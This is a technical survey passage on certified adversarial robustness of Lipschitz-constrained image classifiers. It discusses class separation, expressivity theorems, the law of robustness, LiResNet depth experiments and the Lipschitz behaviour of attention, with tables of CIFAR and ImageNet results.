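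For an image in B, d(x, B) is zero and d(x, A) is at least 2r, so g is at least r, and no perturbation smaller than r can reduce g to zero. The same argument with the signs reversed applies to images in A. So g certifies every training image at radius r. If the closest pair of images from different classes is exactly 2r apart, no classifier can certify both at a larger radius, because their midpoint lies r from each and can have only one label.

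The argument extends to any number of classes. Each training image of class k is assigned a list of scores with √2 · r in position k and zeros elsewhere. The lists for two different classes are 2r apart, which is no more than the distance between the images, so this assignment is 1-Lipschitz on the training set. By Kirszbraun's theorem, it extends to a 1-Lipschitz function on the whole space. The margin is √2 · r on every training image, and dividing by √2 gives a certified radius of r. Adding classes doesn't reduce this radius as long as images of different classes remain at least 2r apart.

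*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) gives a similar proof and measures how far apart the classes are in four datasets. Two of these are SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The reported distances exclude a handful of images in these two datasets that are very noisy or are duplicates with conflicting labels.

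| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

These distances use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value, while the Lipschitz certificates use the Euclidean norm. The Euclidean distance between two images is never smaller than the ℓ∞ distance, so CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in both. But two images of different classes must be at least 0.282 apart in Euclidean distance for a classifier to certify both at the usual radius of 36/255. The measurement therefore doesn't prove that a classifier could certify all of CIFAR-10 at that radius,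 although people often cite it as proof.

The Euclidean distances are almost certainly large enough. Two CIFAR images closer than 0.282 would be near-duplicates, differing by only about 1.3 of the 255 steps in a typical colour value. Yang and colleagues did not measure CIFAR-100 or the full ImageNet, but a few near-duplicates with conflicting labels in those datasets would rule out a few certificates, not half of them.

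Separation implies much less about performance on test images. When A and B are the training sets, g predicts the class of the nearest training image, and distance in pixel values is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. The version of g in Yang and colleagues' proof uses the distance to the set of all possible images of a class, and nobody has that set. Their measurements are consistent with the existence of a classifier that is both accurate and robust on new images, but they don't provide a way to find one.

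### Any decision boundary is available

Béthune and colleagues argue that the constraint does not rule out any decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Any ordinary network has some Lipschitz constant L, even if nobody knows its value. Dividing all the network's scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function that ranks the classes in the same order for every input. This changes neither the accuracy nor the true distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example.

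For plain stacks of layers, the same trick works when every layer must have a norm of at most 1. With ReLU or MinMax activations, multiplying a layer's values by a positive factor before the activation multiplies its output by the same factor. Dividing each weight matrix by its norm, and each bias by the product of the norms up to and including that layer, therefore divides the final scores by the product of all the norms and leaves the predictions unchanged. So for any ordinary network of this kind with 90% clean accuracy, there is a norm-bounded network with the same architecture, number of parameters and accuracy.

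The twin has almost no margin. Suppose the norms multiply to 10,000 and the original network classifies an image with a margin of 10. The twin's margin is 0.001 and its certified radius is 0.0007, which is 200 times too small for ε = 36/255. A norm limit therefore costs such a network clean accuracy only when its designers also want useful certificates. (Exactly orthogonal layers are more restrictive, because dividing a matrix by its norm leaves its smaller singular values below 1.)

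A 1-Lipschitz function can also give the best possible certificates for a given boundary. The signed distance function gives each point its distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Béthune and colleagues prove that this function is 1-Lipschitz for almost any two-class classifier, with a slope of exactly 1 nearly everywhere, and prove a version for many classes. With two classes, the certified radius then equals the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. The boundary can be very jagged. For example, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve, over 160,000 points.

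The constraint limits how steep the function is, but not the shape of the decision boundary. Limiting steepness matters for regression, where the output values themselves must be right, but classification depends only on which score is highest. However, the signed distance function of a good image classifier is an abstract function, and whether a network of norm-bounded layers can approximate it is a question for approximation theory.

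### What sorting networks can compute

Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on a bounded region. Their proof uses two properties of these networks. If the networks can represent two functions, they can also represent the maximum and minimum of those functions. For any two inputs, they can produce any pair of outputs that the Lipschitz limit permits. A variant of the Stone–Weierstrass approximation theorem then shows that repeatedly taking maxima and minima gets arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function.

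But the theorem measures the weight matrices differently than certified networks do. When distances between inputs are Euclidean, each row of the first matrix can have a length of up to 1, and the absolute values in each row of later matrices can add up to at most 1. A layer can therefore make several full-strength copies of a signal. For example, a first matrix can consist of two identical rows of length 1, which give it a spectral norm of √2. If the spectral norm can't exceed 1, each copy must shrink by a factor of √2, and the maximum of two functions built from the copies can be too flat.

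Anil and colleagues left the spectral norm case open. In their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues still describe the transfer to that setting as "not immediate". Béthune and colleagues prove their results for networks defined with the norms from the theorem but use orthogonal matrices in their experiments, so their theory doesn't fully cover the networks they trained.

Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found a simple function that networks of 1-Lipschitz layers with MaxMin cannot represent. It has one input and one output:

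- N(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ −½
- N(x) = −x for −½ ≤ x ≤ ½
- N(x) = x − 1 for x ≥ ½

The graph rises, falls and rises again, always with a slope of 1 or −1. Between −x and x its average slope is 1 − 1/x, which approaches 1 as x grows. Prach and Lampert prove that no network with absolute-value activations can have both this long-range slope and the dip in the middle.

The proof covers every activation made of two straight pieces, because each is a combination of the absolute value and the identity. ReLU, for example, is (x + |x|)/2. MaxMin also amounts to an absolute value between two rotations. Rotating a pair of values by 45 degrees gives their sum and difference (divided by √2). Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back gives the larger and the smaller value. This problem does not arise without norm limits. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural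 networks* cites a theorem that ordinary ReLU networks can represent every piecewise-linear function of d inputs with a depth of about log₂(d + 1), or 12 for a CIFAR image.

Prach and Lampert's proof concerns exact representation on the whole number line, whereas pixel values lie between 0 and 1. To test a bounded range, they trained networks with three dense layers on 1,000 points between −3 and 3. They report that approximating the function well with MaxMin seemed impossible there too. This result is evidence of a limitation on bounded inputs, but it doesn't prove one.

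One remedy is to use a zigzag function as the activation, with two learned thresholds where the slope changes. Networks with this N-activation can represent any 1-Lipschitz piecewise-linear function of one input. If the function has k kinks, a network with two values per layer, k + 5 linear layers and 1.5k + 5 activations is enough. Earlier researchers had shown that learned activations with three straight pieces can represent the same functions, but they needed three learning rates and extra loss terms to train them.

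There is no such proof for functions with thousands of inputs. Prach and Lampert tried the N-activation in image classification with AOL, CPL and SOC layers and called it a "competitive replacement" for MaxMin. If the limits of MaxMin caused much of the shortfall in CRA, an activation without those limits should have brought a clear gain. Prach and Lampert caution that greater expressiveness doesn't obviously lead to higher CRA.

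Skip connections also avoid the limitation for functions with one output. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* gives an approximation result for ReLU networks with these connections, then extends it to networks that also contain sorting layers and need a width of only d + 3. Brau and colleagues describe the question as open for functions with several outputs.

The open question matters less for classifiers than it may seem, because each class can have its own network. Suppose the score of class k is −d(x, A_k), where d(x, A_k) is the distance from x to the nearest training image of that class. Each score is 1-Lipschitz. On a training image, the correct score is 0 and every other score is at most −2r, so the margin is at least 2r. The certified radius is half the margin, as for a smoothed classifier, so it is at least r. In principle, norm-bounded networks with skip connections can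 therefore certify every training image at almost the radius that the separation allows, but the proof gives no upper bound on the depth they need.

### Corners need extra capacity

A network may have the right decision boundary but still need more capacity before its Lipschitz bound can certify the points around that boundary. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) attributes this to the shape of the functions that such networks compute.

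If any Lipschitz function is allowed, then for every decision boundary there is one, essentially the signed distance to the boundary, whose certificates cover exactly the robust points. But networks with ReLU or MinMax are piecewise linear, so their contour lines consist of straight segments. The points at a fixed distance from a corner form an arc, which a finite number of straight segments can only approximate. A better approximation requires more segments and so more neurons.

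In Leino's example, one class occupies the quadrant of the plane where both coordinates are negative, and the other class occupies the rest. The function max(x₁, x₂) represents this boundary with two hidden neurons and a Lipschitz constant of 1. The point (0.1, 0.1) lies 0.141 from the boundary, but the function's value there, and so the certified radius, is only 0.1. In d dimensions, the point with every coordinate equal to 0.1 lies 0.1 · √d from the boundary, but its certified radius is still 0.1.

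The loss therefore grows quickly with the number of flat faces that meet at the corner. Consider the cube of side ε that touches the corner from outside the quadrant. The simple function certifies no point inside this cube at radius ε. In two dimensions, 79% of the cube lies within ε of the boundary, so most of these points should not be certified. In ten dimensions, only 0.25% does, so nearly every uncertified point in the cube is safe at that radius.

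Leino then trained MinMax networks on points in the plane, with one class curving around the corner at a distance of exactly ε from the boundary. Two hidden neurons are enough to separate the classes robustly. With 20 neurons, the CRA was higher than the two-neuron solution could reach, but it came close to 100% only with 200 neurons, 100 times as many as it takes to separate the classes.

The networks that were too small blunted the corner of the boundary, which made it easier to certify but no longer ideal for the data. Leino infers that too little capacity for certification may show up partly as underfitting, rather than as robust points that lack a certificate. This complicates the comparison with AutoAttack, in which only about 7% of CIFAR-100 test images were neither broken by the attack nor certified. That low figure doesn't show that Leino's effect is small, because some of the effect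 could be hidden among the clean errors.

The factor of 100 is hard to apply to images because the example's classes are no further from the boundary than certification requires. If they were twice as far, two neurons would certify every point, since outside the quadrant max(x₁, x₂) is at least the distance to the boundary divided by √2. Images of different classes are probably much further apart than certification at 36/255 requires, but a corner where a thousand faces meet could use up a factor of about 30. How much of the extra distance remains depends on the corners near real images, which Leino did not study.

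Leino also warns that extra neurons may not help on test images. Training rounds off the corners only where this is necessary for the training images, so a test image near another corner can lack a certificate even if the network classifies it correctly and robustly. Leino proposes smooth activation functions instead, and suggests that randomized smoothing may be ahead partly because it produces curved contour lines.

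### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a minimum number of parameters for fitting data smoothly. They consider n training inputs with d values each, labels between −1 and 1, and a family of functions with p adjustable parameters. The law has three main assumptions:

- Label noise: even when the input is known, the label keeps some randomness, with average variance σ² above zero.
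- Isoperimetry: a function with a small Lipschitz constant gives nearly the same output for most random inputs. The probability that it differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant.
- Bounded weights: the parameters have limited size, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.

Suppose a function in the family fits the training labels better than the noise should allow, with a mean squared error of at most σ² − η. Then, with high probability, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

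(η/σ) · √(nd/p),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Fitting n labels without regard to smoothness takes about n parameters. Keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd, which is d times as many.

In the simplest case, each label is randomly 1 or −1. By isoperimetry, the outputs of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L cluster around a single value, so it cannot output both 1 and −1 often. At least one of these outputs has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that the function matches all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). With N functions to choose from, the chance that any of them fits is at most about N · exp(−nd/L²). A family with p bounded parameters behaves roughly like e^p distinct functions, so a fit is very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L².

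Norm-bounded networks largely satisfy the assumption about weights by construction, because no entry of a matrix with norm 1 can exceed 1. Bubeck and Sellke prove that without this assumption the law can fail for networks with three layers. Networks with two layers do not need the assumption. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law for them up to a logarithmic factor, according to Peter (2026) in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*. Adding depth does not avoid the law either. The general bound for a network with D layers is weaker by a factor of √D, but this factor nearly disappears if the product of the layer norms is controlled.

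A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values and an ImageNet crop has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528, so

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: nd = 50,000 × 3,072 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁸
- ImageNet: nd = 1.28 million × 150,528 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹¹

BRONet-L has 68 million parameters on CIFAR-100, a little under half of the first figure. LiResNet has 86 million on ImageNet, less than one two-thousandth of the second. Taken at face value, these numbers would explain why ImageNet is so difficult.

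### Why the real requirement may be much lower

Image data has a lower effective dimension than the number of pixel values, because neighbouring pixels are similar and natural photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images. In some such cases, the law still holds with the effective dimension in place of d. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, though they doubt that these estimates measure exactly the dimension the law uses. With 40 dimensions, nd for ImageNet falls to about 5 × 10⁷, which is below the size of LiResNet.

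Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST. In those experiments, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters. They call the comparison "highly speculative" because the experiments measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, not training error and Lipschitz constants.

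"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" suggested that robust ImageNet models might need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, and that none existed yet because networks were too small. That estimate uses 14 million images, about eleven times as many as the standard training set. With the standard 1.28 million images, the same reasoning gives roughly 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ parameters.

The factor d also depends on isoperimetry, which nobody has established for photographs. If the outputs of smooth functions cluster less tightly, the guaranteed minimum is lower. Bubeck and Sellke note that their argument gives a minimum of about n√d parameters under a weaker condition. Peter recovers the original law under similar conditions, but only while a complexity term that grows with the number of parameters stays below 61 times the number of training examples. On CIFAR that would mean fewer than about 3 million parameters.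 *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) assumes only that the inputs are bounded, and the factor d disappears.

| Assumption about the images | Minimum for a Lipschitz constant near 1 | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | nd | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Weaker (exponential) concentration | n√d | 2.8 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Bounded inputs only | n | 5 × 10⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁶ |

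There is an even larger correction for scale. All these minimums are for a Lipschitz constant near 1 when the inputs have a length of about 1 and the labels are 1 and −1. Certified image classifiers work in different units. CIFAR pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so a typical image lies about R = 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 14 from the average image. To certify labels of 1 and −1 at radius r, a function may have a slope of up to 1/r. After shrinking the images to length 1, that becomes a Lipschitz constant of R/r. Putting this into the law gives

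p ≳ nd · (r/R)².

For CIFAR at r = 36/255, R/r is about 100, and the minimum falls from 1.5 × 10⁸ to about 16,000 parameters. This is fewer than the number of training images, so requiring smoothness adds no parameters beyond those already needed to fit noisy labels. For ImageNet, R is about 97, and the minimum is about 400,000 parameters at r = 36/255 and 20 million at r = 1.

These estimates are rough because they ignore constants and logarithms. They would also rise if the images formed tight clusters, because R would then be the spread within a cluster. At a radius of 36/255, the existing networks have far more parameters than the law requires. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, LiResNet exceeds the estimate only by a factor of about four, so it could still be too small.

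### A necessary condition

Having more than the minimum number of parameters doesn't make a network robust. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are also enough to fit the training labels smoothly, by constructing a function with a bump of the right height around every training image. But nd is the number of pixel values in the training set, and this function stores them all. It outputs zero for any image that isn't close to a training image.

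A large number of parameters does not by itself make a network robust. Peter cites a 2023 study by Bombari and colleagues of random-feature models, which train only their last layer. By the study's measure of sensitivity, these models are not robust at any size, while another family of models becomes robust once it has about nd parameters. The largest SLL model for CIFAR-100, a Lipschitz-bounded network, has more parameters than even the uncorrected figure of 1.5 × 10⁸, but a lower CRA than the much smaller BRONet.

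The law also applies only to functions that fit the training labels below the noise level. Most photographs in these datasets have a clear subject, so the noise may be small, and without noise the law gives no minimum. Prach and Lampert set the law aside because they want good results on test images, which don't require a perfect fit to the training set.

### A small 1-Lipschitz network that memorises noise

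Béthune and colleagues tested expressive power by replacing every CIFAR-100 training label with a random one. Random labels have no connection to the images, so a network can only memorise them. Their network had two orthogonal layers of 1,024 neurons, a normalised output layer and sorting activations, with about 4.3 million parameters. It predicted the random label for 99.8% of the training images and certified 91% at ε = 36/255. With another loss, the certified share was only 38%. The Lipschitz bound, estimated by power iteration, was 1.002. Test accuracy was 1%, the rate expected from guessing among a hundred classes.

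The network has 4.3 million parameters, about 36 times fewer than nd, even though random labels are the kind of noise the law covers. Correcting for scale resolves the apparent contradiction, since 4.3 million is far above both 16,000 and the number of training images.

The experiment also gives evidence about separation in Euclidean distance, which the ℓ∞ measurements do not. Two images with different labels can both be certified at a radius of 36/255 only if they are at least 0.282 apart. Random labels differ for 99% of pairs, so nearly all pairs among the roughly 45,000 certified images must be that far apart. A lack of separation therefore cannot explain a CRA of 40% on CIFAR-100.

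A general inability of norm-bounded layers to fit 50,000 images with a useful margin cannot explain the difficulty either. The 2023 networks may still have underfit as reported, because they had to fit many randomly distorted versions of each image, while Béthune and colleagues used no augmentation. If so, the cause is the training task, the convolutional architecture or the optimisation, and not the norm constraint alone.

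The remaining expressivity explanation concerns efficiency. Norm-bounded networks may need many more parameters than ordinary ones, or other activations, to represent functions that recognise new images with large margins. Leino's corners provide a mechanism for this, and the law of robustness does not rule it out at a radius of 1 on ImageNet. No theorem so far shows that the existing networks are too small for CIFAR-100 at a radius of 36/255.

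## Why did deeper networks stop improving?

Ordinary image classifiers became far more accurate as researchers added layers, but Lipschitz-bounded networks did not. Hu, Zou and colleagues plotted CRA against depth for the best published CIFAR-100 results from networks with BCOP, Cayley and SOC layers. In all three families, CRA fell beyond a certain number of layers. Skip connections had overcome a similar problem in ordinary networks, but several papers found that Lipschitz-bounded networks with skip connections had a lower CRA on CIFAR-10 than plain convolutional ones.

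In principle, extra layers shouldn't lower accuracy, since any the network doesn't need can pass their input through unchanged. The usual explanation is that the computed Lipschitz bound becomes looser as the network gets deeper.

### How loose bounds compound

In the product bound, the layers' errors multiply. If each layer's bound is 5% too high, the product is too high by a factor of 1.8 after 12 layers and 5.8 after 36.

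Skip connections can make the error per layer much larger. A conventional residual block computes x + g(x), where the residual branch g is a small network of two or three layers. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the triangle inequality gives a bound of 1 + K for the block. This bound is exact only if g can push two inputs apart along the line that already separates them.

If g rotates its input by 90 degrees and halves its length, then K = 0.5 and g(x) is perpendicular to x. By Pythagoras' theorem, the block x + g(x) stretches every vector by √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.118, while the usual bound, 1 + K, is 1.5. Twelve consecutive blocks stretch vectors by 1.118¹² ≈ 3.8, but the bound is 1.5¹² ≈ 130, so every certified radius is 34 times smaller than it could be. An image that could be certified at a radius of 0.5 is certified at only 0.015, about a tenth of the usual ε. With 36 blocks, the radii are about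 39,000 times too small.

Hu, Zou and colleagues argue that 1 + K is rarely tight because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, as in this example. However, a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst direction rather than a typical one. If g is a large square matrix of independent random numbers with norm 0.5, the block's true norm is about 1.37, so the bound of 1.5 is about 10% too high per block, or about three times too high over 12 blocks. The rotation example is therefore a severe case, and the error in a trained network depends on what the branches have learned.

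A loose bound also affects training, because GloRo training pushes K down to keep the bound small. To keep the bound at 2, K can average only about 0.06 with 12 blocks and about 0.02 with 36. Adding blocks does not give the network more freedom. If the blocks have a combined bound of B, each one adds at most K times the bound of the blocks before it to the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the stack's output and its input, and these additions sum to B − 1. The stack therefore equals the identity plus a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most B − 1, whether it has 6 blocks or 36.

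One remedy is to average the two paths instead of adding them. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, adopt this from earlier work. In a network with N blocks, each block computes

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · g(x),

which is 1-Lipschitz whenever g is. The bound can no longer explode, but it can still be loose. If every g is a 90-degree rotation at full length, 12 averaged blocks shrink all vectors to 37% of their length, so a bound of 1 is 2.7 times too high. The factor stays near 2.7 at any depth.

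The residual layers CPL and SLL avoid the 1 + K bound in another way. The branch in a CPL layer can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, which would usually give a bound of 3, but the layer's special form guarantees a constant of at most 1 for the whole layer.

### The LiResNet design

Hu, Zou and colleagues solved the problem by moving the activation function out of the block. Their linear residual block computes

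x + Conv(x),

where Conv is a single convolution, and a MinMax activation follows. Since both terms are linear, their sum is also a convolution. Its kernel is the kernel of Conv with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. Power iteration on this merged kernel gives the norm of the whole block directly, without the triangle inequality. In the rotation example, it would return 1.118 instead of 1.5. The product over many blocks can still be loose.

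LiResNet, short for Linear ResNet, has four parts:

- The stem is one convolution that turns the image into a 16 × 16 grid of features. For ImageNet, it cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels.
- The backbone is a stack of linear residual blocks, each followed by MinMax. The grid size and the number of channels stay constant throughout.
- The neck is a convolution and a dense layer that turn the grid into a list of 2,048 features, or 4,096 for ImageNet.
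- The head is a linear layer that computes the class scores from normalised weights.

In the backbone, each branch also has a learned multiplier for every channel and a fixed factor of 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks.

Each LiResNet block merges into one convolution, so a plain convolutional network with the same kernel sizes can compute anything a LiResNet can. The skip connection changes only how the network trains. Hu, Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the benefit to gradients that propagate better through many layers. So if a LiResNet outperforms a plain network of the same shape, training must have failed to find weights that would have let the plain network do as well.

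### What depth and width added

Hu, Zou and colleagues then trained a plain convolutional network, a conventional ResNet and a LiResNet at three depths. All had 256 channels and used GloRo training with EMMA, a loss that the same paper introduced. The table gives CRA at ε = 36/255.

| Dataset | Blocks | Convolutional (%) | ResNet (%) | LiResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
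| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | did not converge | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5 | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | did not converge | 33.6 | 38.0 |

The plain network does almost as well as LiResNet with 6 blocks, gets worse with 12 and cannot be trained with 18. It can represent everything that LiResNet can, so this is a failure of optimisation. The ResNet trains at every depth but has a lower CRA even with 6 blocks. Its CRA stays flat as depth increases in the results Hu, Zou and colleagues report, although they write that its performance decreases. A flat CRA would be expected if the 1 + K bound gives the stack the same total allowance at any depth.

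On CIFAR-100, LiResNet leads the ResNet by 3.7 points with 6 blocks and 4.4 points with 18, so most of the linear block's benefit is already present in a shallow network. Tripling the depth added only 0.8 points.

The same paper also varied LiResNet's depth up to 36 blocks and its width from 64 to 512 channels.

| Blocks | Channels | CIFAR-10 CRA (%) | CIFAR-100 CRA (%) | Tiny-ImageNet CRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
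| 6 | 256 | 65.5 | 37.2 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 256 | 66.3 | 37.8 | 30.3 |
| 18 | 256 | 66.6 | 38.0 | 30.6 |
| 24 | 256 | 66.8 | 38.2 | 30.7 |
| 30 | 256 | 66.9 | 38.4 | 30.6 |
| 36 | 256 | 66.9 | 38.3 | 30.4 |
| 12 | 64 | 64.6 | 36.5 | 28.7 |
| 12 | 128 | 65.6 | 37.5 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 512 | 66.9 | 38.3 | 30.6 |

On CIFAR-100, CRA rises by 1.0 points between 6 and 24 blocks and then stays level. On Tiny-ImageNet it peaks at 24 blocks and falls slightly, although the decline is no larger than the noise. (The paper gives both 30.0% and 30.3% for the Tiny-ImageNet network with 12 blocks and 256 channels.)

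Hu, Zou and colleagues describe width as the more reliable way to improve the network, but the number of weights in a convolution grows with the square of the number of channels. Going from 64 to 512 channels multiplied the backbone's weights by 64 and raised CRA on CIFAR-100 by 1.8 points, or about 0.3 points per doubling of the weights.

The network with 36 blocks and 256 channels has the same CRA on both CIFAR datasets as the one with 12 blocks and 512 channels, which has only a third more weights in its backbone. Adding depth was therefore not clearly a worse use of parameters than adding width. Once the linear block had made deep networks trainable, adding convolutional weights through either depth or width improved CRA little.

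### Adding capacity with dense layers

In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues looked for other ways to add capacity. They started from the LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels, trained with generated data, and changed one thing at a time.

The first attempt used spatial MLPs, which mix information between distant parts of an image. A spatial MLP adds a weighted sum of the values at all 256 grid positions to the value at each position. The weights are learned but don't depend on the image, so the layer is linear and power iteration can find its norm. The next attempt used dense layers, which connect every feature to every other feature. These layers came after the neck, and each had 2,048 neurons and therefore about 4.2 million weights.

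| Change to LiResNet | CIFAR-10 CRA (%) | CIFAR-100 CRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| 8 spatial MLPs after the backbone | 70.2 | 41.2 |
| 1 spatial MLP after every convolution | 70.3 | 41.7 |
| 8 dense layers | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| 16 dense layers | 73.7 | 44.0 |
| 8 dense layers, Cholesky orthogonalisation in the neck | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| As above, with CHORD layers as the 8 dense layers | 75.6 | 46.5 |

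Spatial MLPs made almost no difference, even when Hu, Leino and colleagues gave separate groups of channels their own weights. Eight dense layers added 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, and another eight added less than half a point. Hu, Leino and colleagues note that dense layers this large tend to overfit in ordinary training, and suggest that the Lipschitz constraint prevents this.

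Orthogonalising the dense layers added a further 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100. In a Cholesky-orthogonalised residual dense (CHORD) layer, the optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix V, and Cholesky orthogonalisation turns I + V into an orthogonal matrix. Adding the identity matrix makes a stack of these layers easier to train, as it does in LiResNet.

GloRo training works less well for dense layers than for convolutions. Dense layers need many more training steps to become nearly orthogonal, because power iteration takes more steps when the direction it computes has thousands of components. With the final training setup, dense layers with GloRo training reached a CRA of 48.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 50.1% for CHORD, 49.8% for the matrix exponential and 49.1% for Cayley. Sandwich and SLL layers reached 48.3% and 48.9%. CHORD was also the fastest of the three orthogonal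 versions, at 32 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, compared with 38 for Cayley and 51 for the matrix exponential.

The gain from dense layers was much smaller without generated data. On the original CIFAR-100 images, all the changes together gained only 0.7 points over the plain LiResNet, or 1.9 points in the re-run by Lai and colleagues. With generated data, the same changes to the architecture gained 5 points. The comparison isn't exact, because Hu, Leino and colleagues trained for a larger radius than in the earlier paper, which may have lowered their CRA at 36/255. But it suggests the extra layers help mainly when there are enough images to train them on.

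### Was over-regularisation the cause?

Hu, Leino and colleagues hypothesise that deeper networks stopped improving because the looseness in each layer's bound accumulates, "causing overly-deep models to become over-regularized". Training then holds the network to a much stricter limit than the certificate needs, so the network cannot use the added layers.

One could test this hypothesis directly by training the same design at several depths and searching each network for the largest ratio of output change to input change, as Leino and colleagues did for their smaller networks. If the hypothesis is right, this ratio should fall further below the product bound as depth increases. Neither of the two LiResNet papers reports such a measurement.

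The indirect evidence is mixed. LiResNet's advantage over the conventional ResNet supports the hypothesis, since LiResNet's block has a tighter bound. The advantage of orthogonal dense layers also supports it, because the product bound for a stack of orthogonal layers is exact. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that LipNeXt, the 2026 design with orthogonal layers, kept improving with depth up to 64 blocks in tests on part of ImageNet.

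But the BCOP, Cayley and SOC networks also have orthogonal layers, and their CRA still fell with depth, which loose layer bounds cannot explain. These networks may have had the same training problem that ruined the plain convolutional network with 18 blocks. The simplest form of the hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the GloRo result, because adding eight dense layers raised CRA even though it added eight factors to the product of norms.

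Another experiment shows that a good bound for the residual block is not enough. When Hu, Zou and colleagues replaced the blocks of their 12-block, 512-channel network with 1-Lipschitz SLL layers, CRA on CIFAR-100 fell from 38.3% to 30.2%. This result is uncertain because the error in the public SLL code became known only later.

Loose bounds therefore probably explain why conventional residual blocks did badly. They are a weaker explanation for LiResNet's plateau, because nobody has shown that its bound loosens with depth, and the dense layers show that the network could still use more parameters of another kind.

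### Why attention has no Lipschitz bound

Transformers were the other obvious way to build larger networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a token. Its self-attention layers replace every token with a weighted average of all the tokens. Each layer scores every pair of tokens using their dot product, then applies the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

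A small example shows how sensitive attention can be to its input. Suppose three tokens are the single numbers 0, 100 and −100, and the score of a pair is their product. The first token's scores are all 0, so it weights every token equally and its output is the average, 0. If the first token changes to 0.1, its scores for the other two become 10 and −10, the softmax puts almost all the weight on the second token, and the output rises to nearly 100, about 1,000 times the change in the input. If the other tokens are 1,000 and −1,000, a change of 0.01 has the same effect on the weights, and the output changes by about 100,000 times as much as the input.

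Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the factor has no upper limit. With single-number tokens, the output for a token at 0 has a slope of

a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/N,

where N is the number of tokens and the constant a comes from the layer's weights. The variance can be as large as one likes. They also show that adding bias terms to the layer doesn't help.

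Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded, and pixel values lie between 0 and 1. But the constant depends on the range of the tokens that reach the layer, which can grow from layer to layer. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds on this constant increase with both the number of tokens and their size. Transformers normally control token size with layer normalisation, which divides each token by its own standard deviation. Brau and colleagues point out that layer normalisation has no Lipschitz bound either, because the division amplifies small changes without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero.

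Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which scores a pair of tokens by the negative of their squared distance instead of their dot product. If the layer also applies the same weight matrix to both tokens in a pair, it has a Lipschitz bound for inputs of any magnitude. However, the Euclidean bound grows roughly as √N · log N, where N is the number of tokens. With 256 tokens, one 64-dimensional attention head and weight matrices of norm 1, their formula gives a bound of about 29 for one layer. The product for 12 such layers exceeds 10¹⁷.

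### Lipschitz transformers on CIFAR

Hu, Zou and colleagues built several transformers from Lipschitz parts, each with 12 blocks and 256 channels. Some used OLSA, a 1-Lipschitz form of self-attention, and others used a spatial MLP instead. The researchers also varied the feed-forward part of each block, which processes every token separately and normally has a conventional skip connection.

| Mixing between patches | Feed-forward part | CIFAR-10 CRA (%) | CIFAR-100 CRA (%) |
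|---|---|---|---|
| OLSA attention | Conventional residual | 56.6 | 28.4 |
| Spatial MLP | Conventional residual | 62.6 | 33.7 |
| Spatial MLP | Linear residual | 63.3 | 36.5 |
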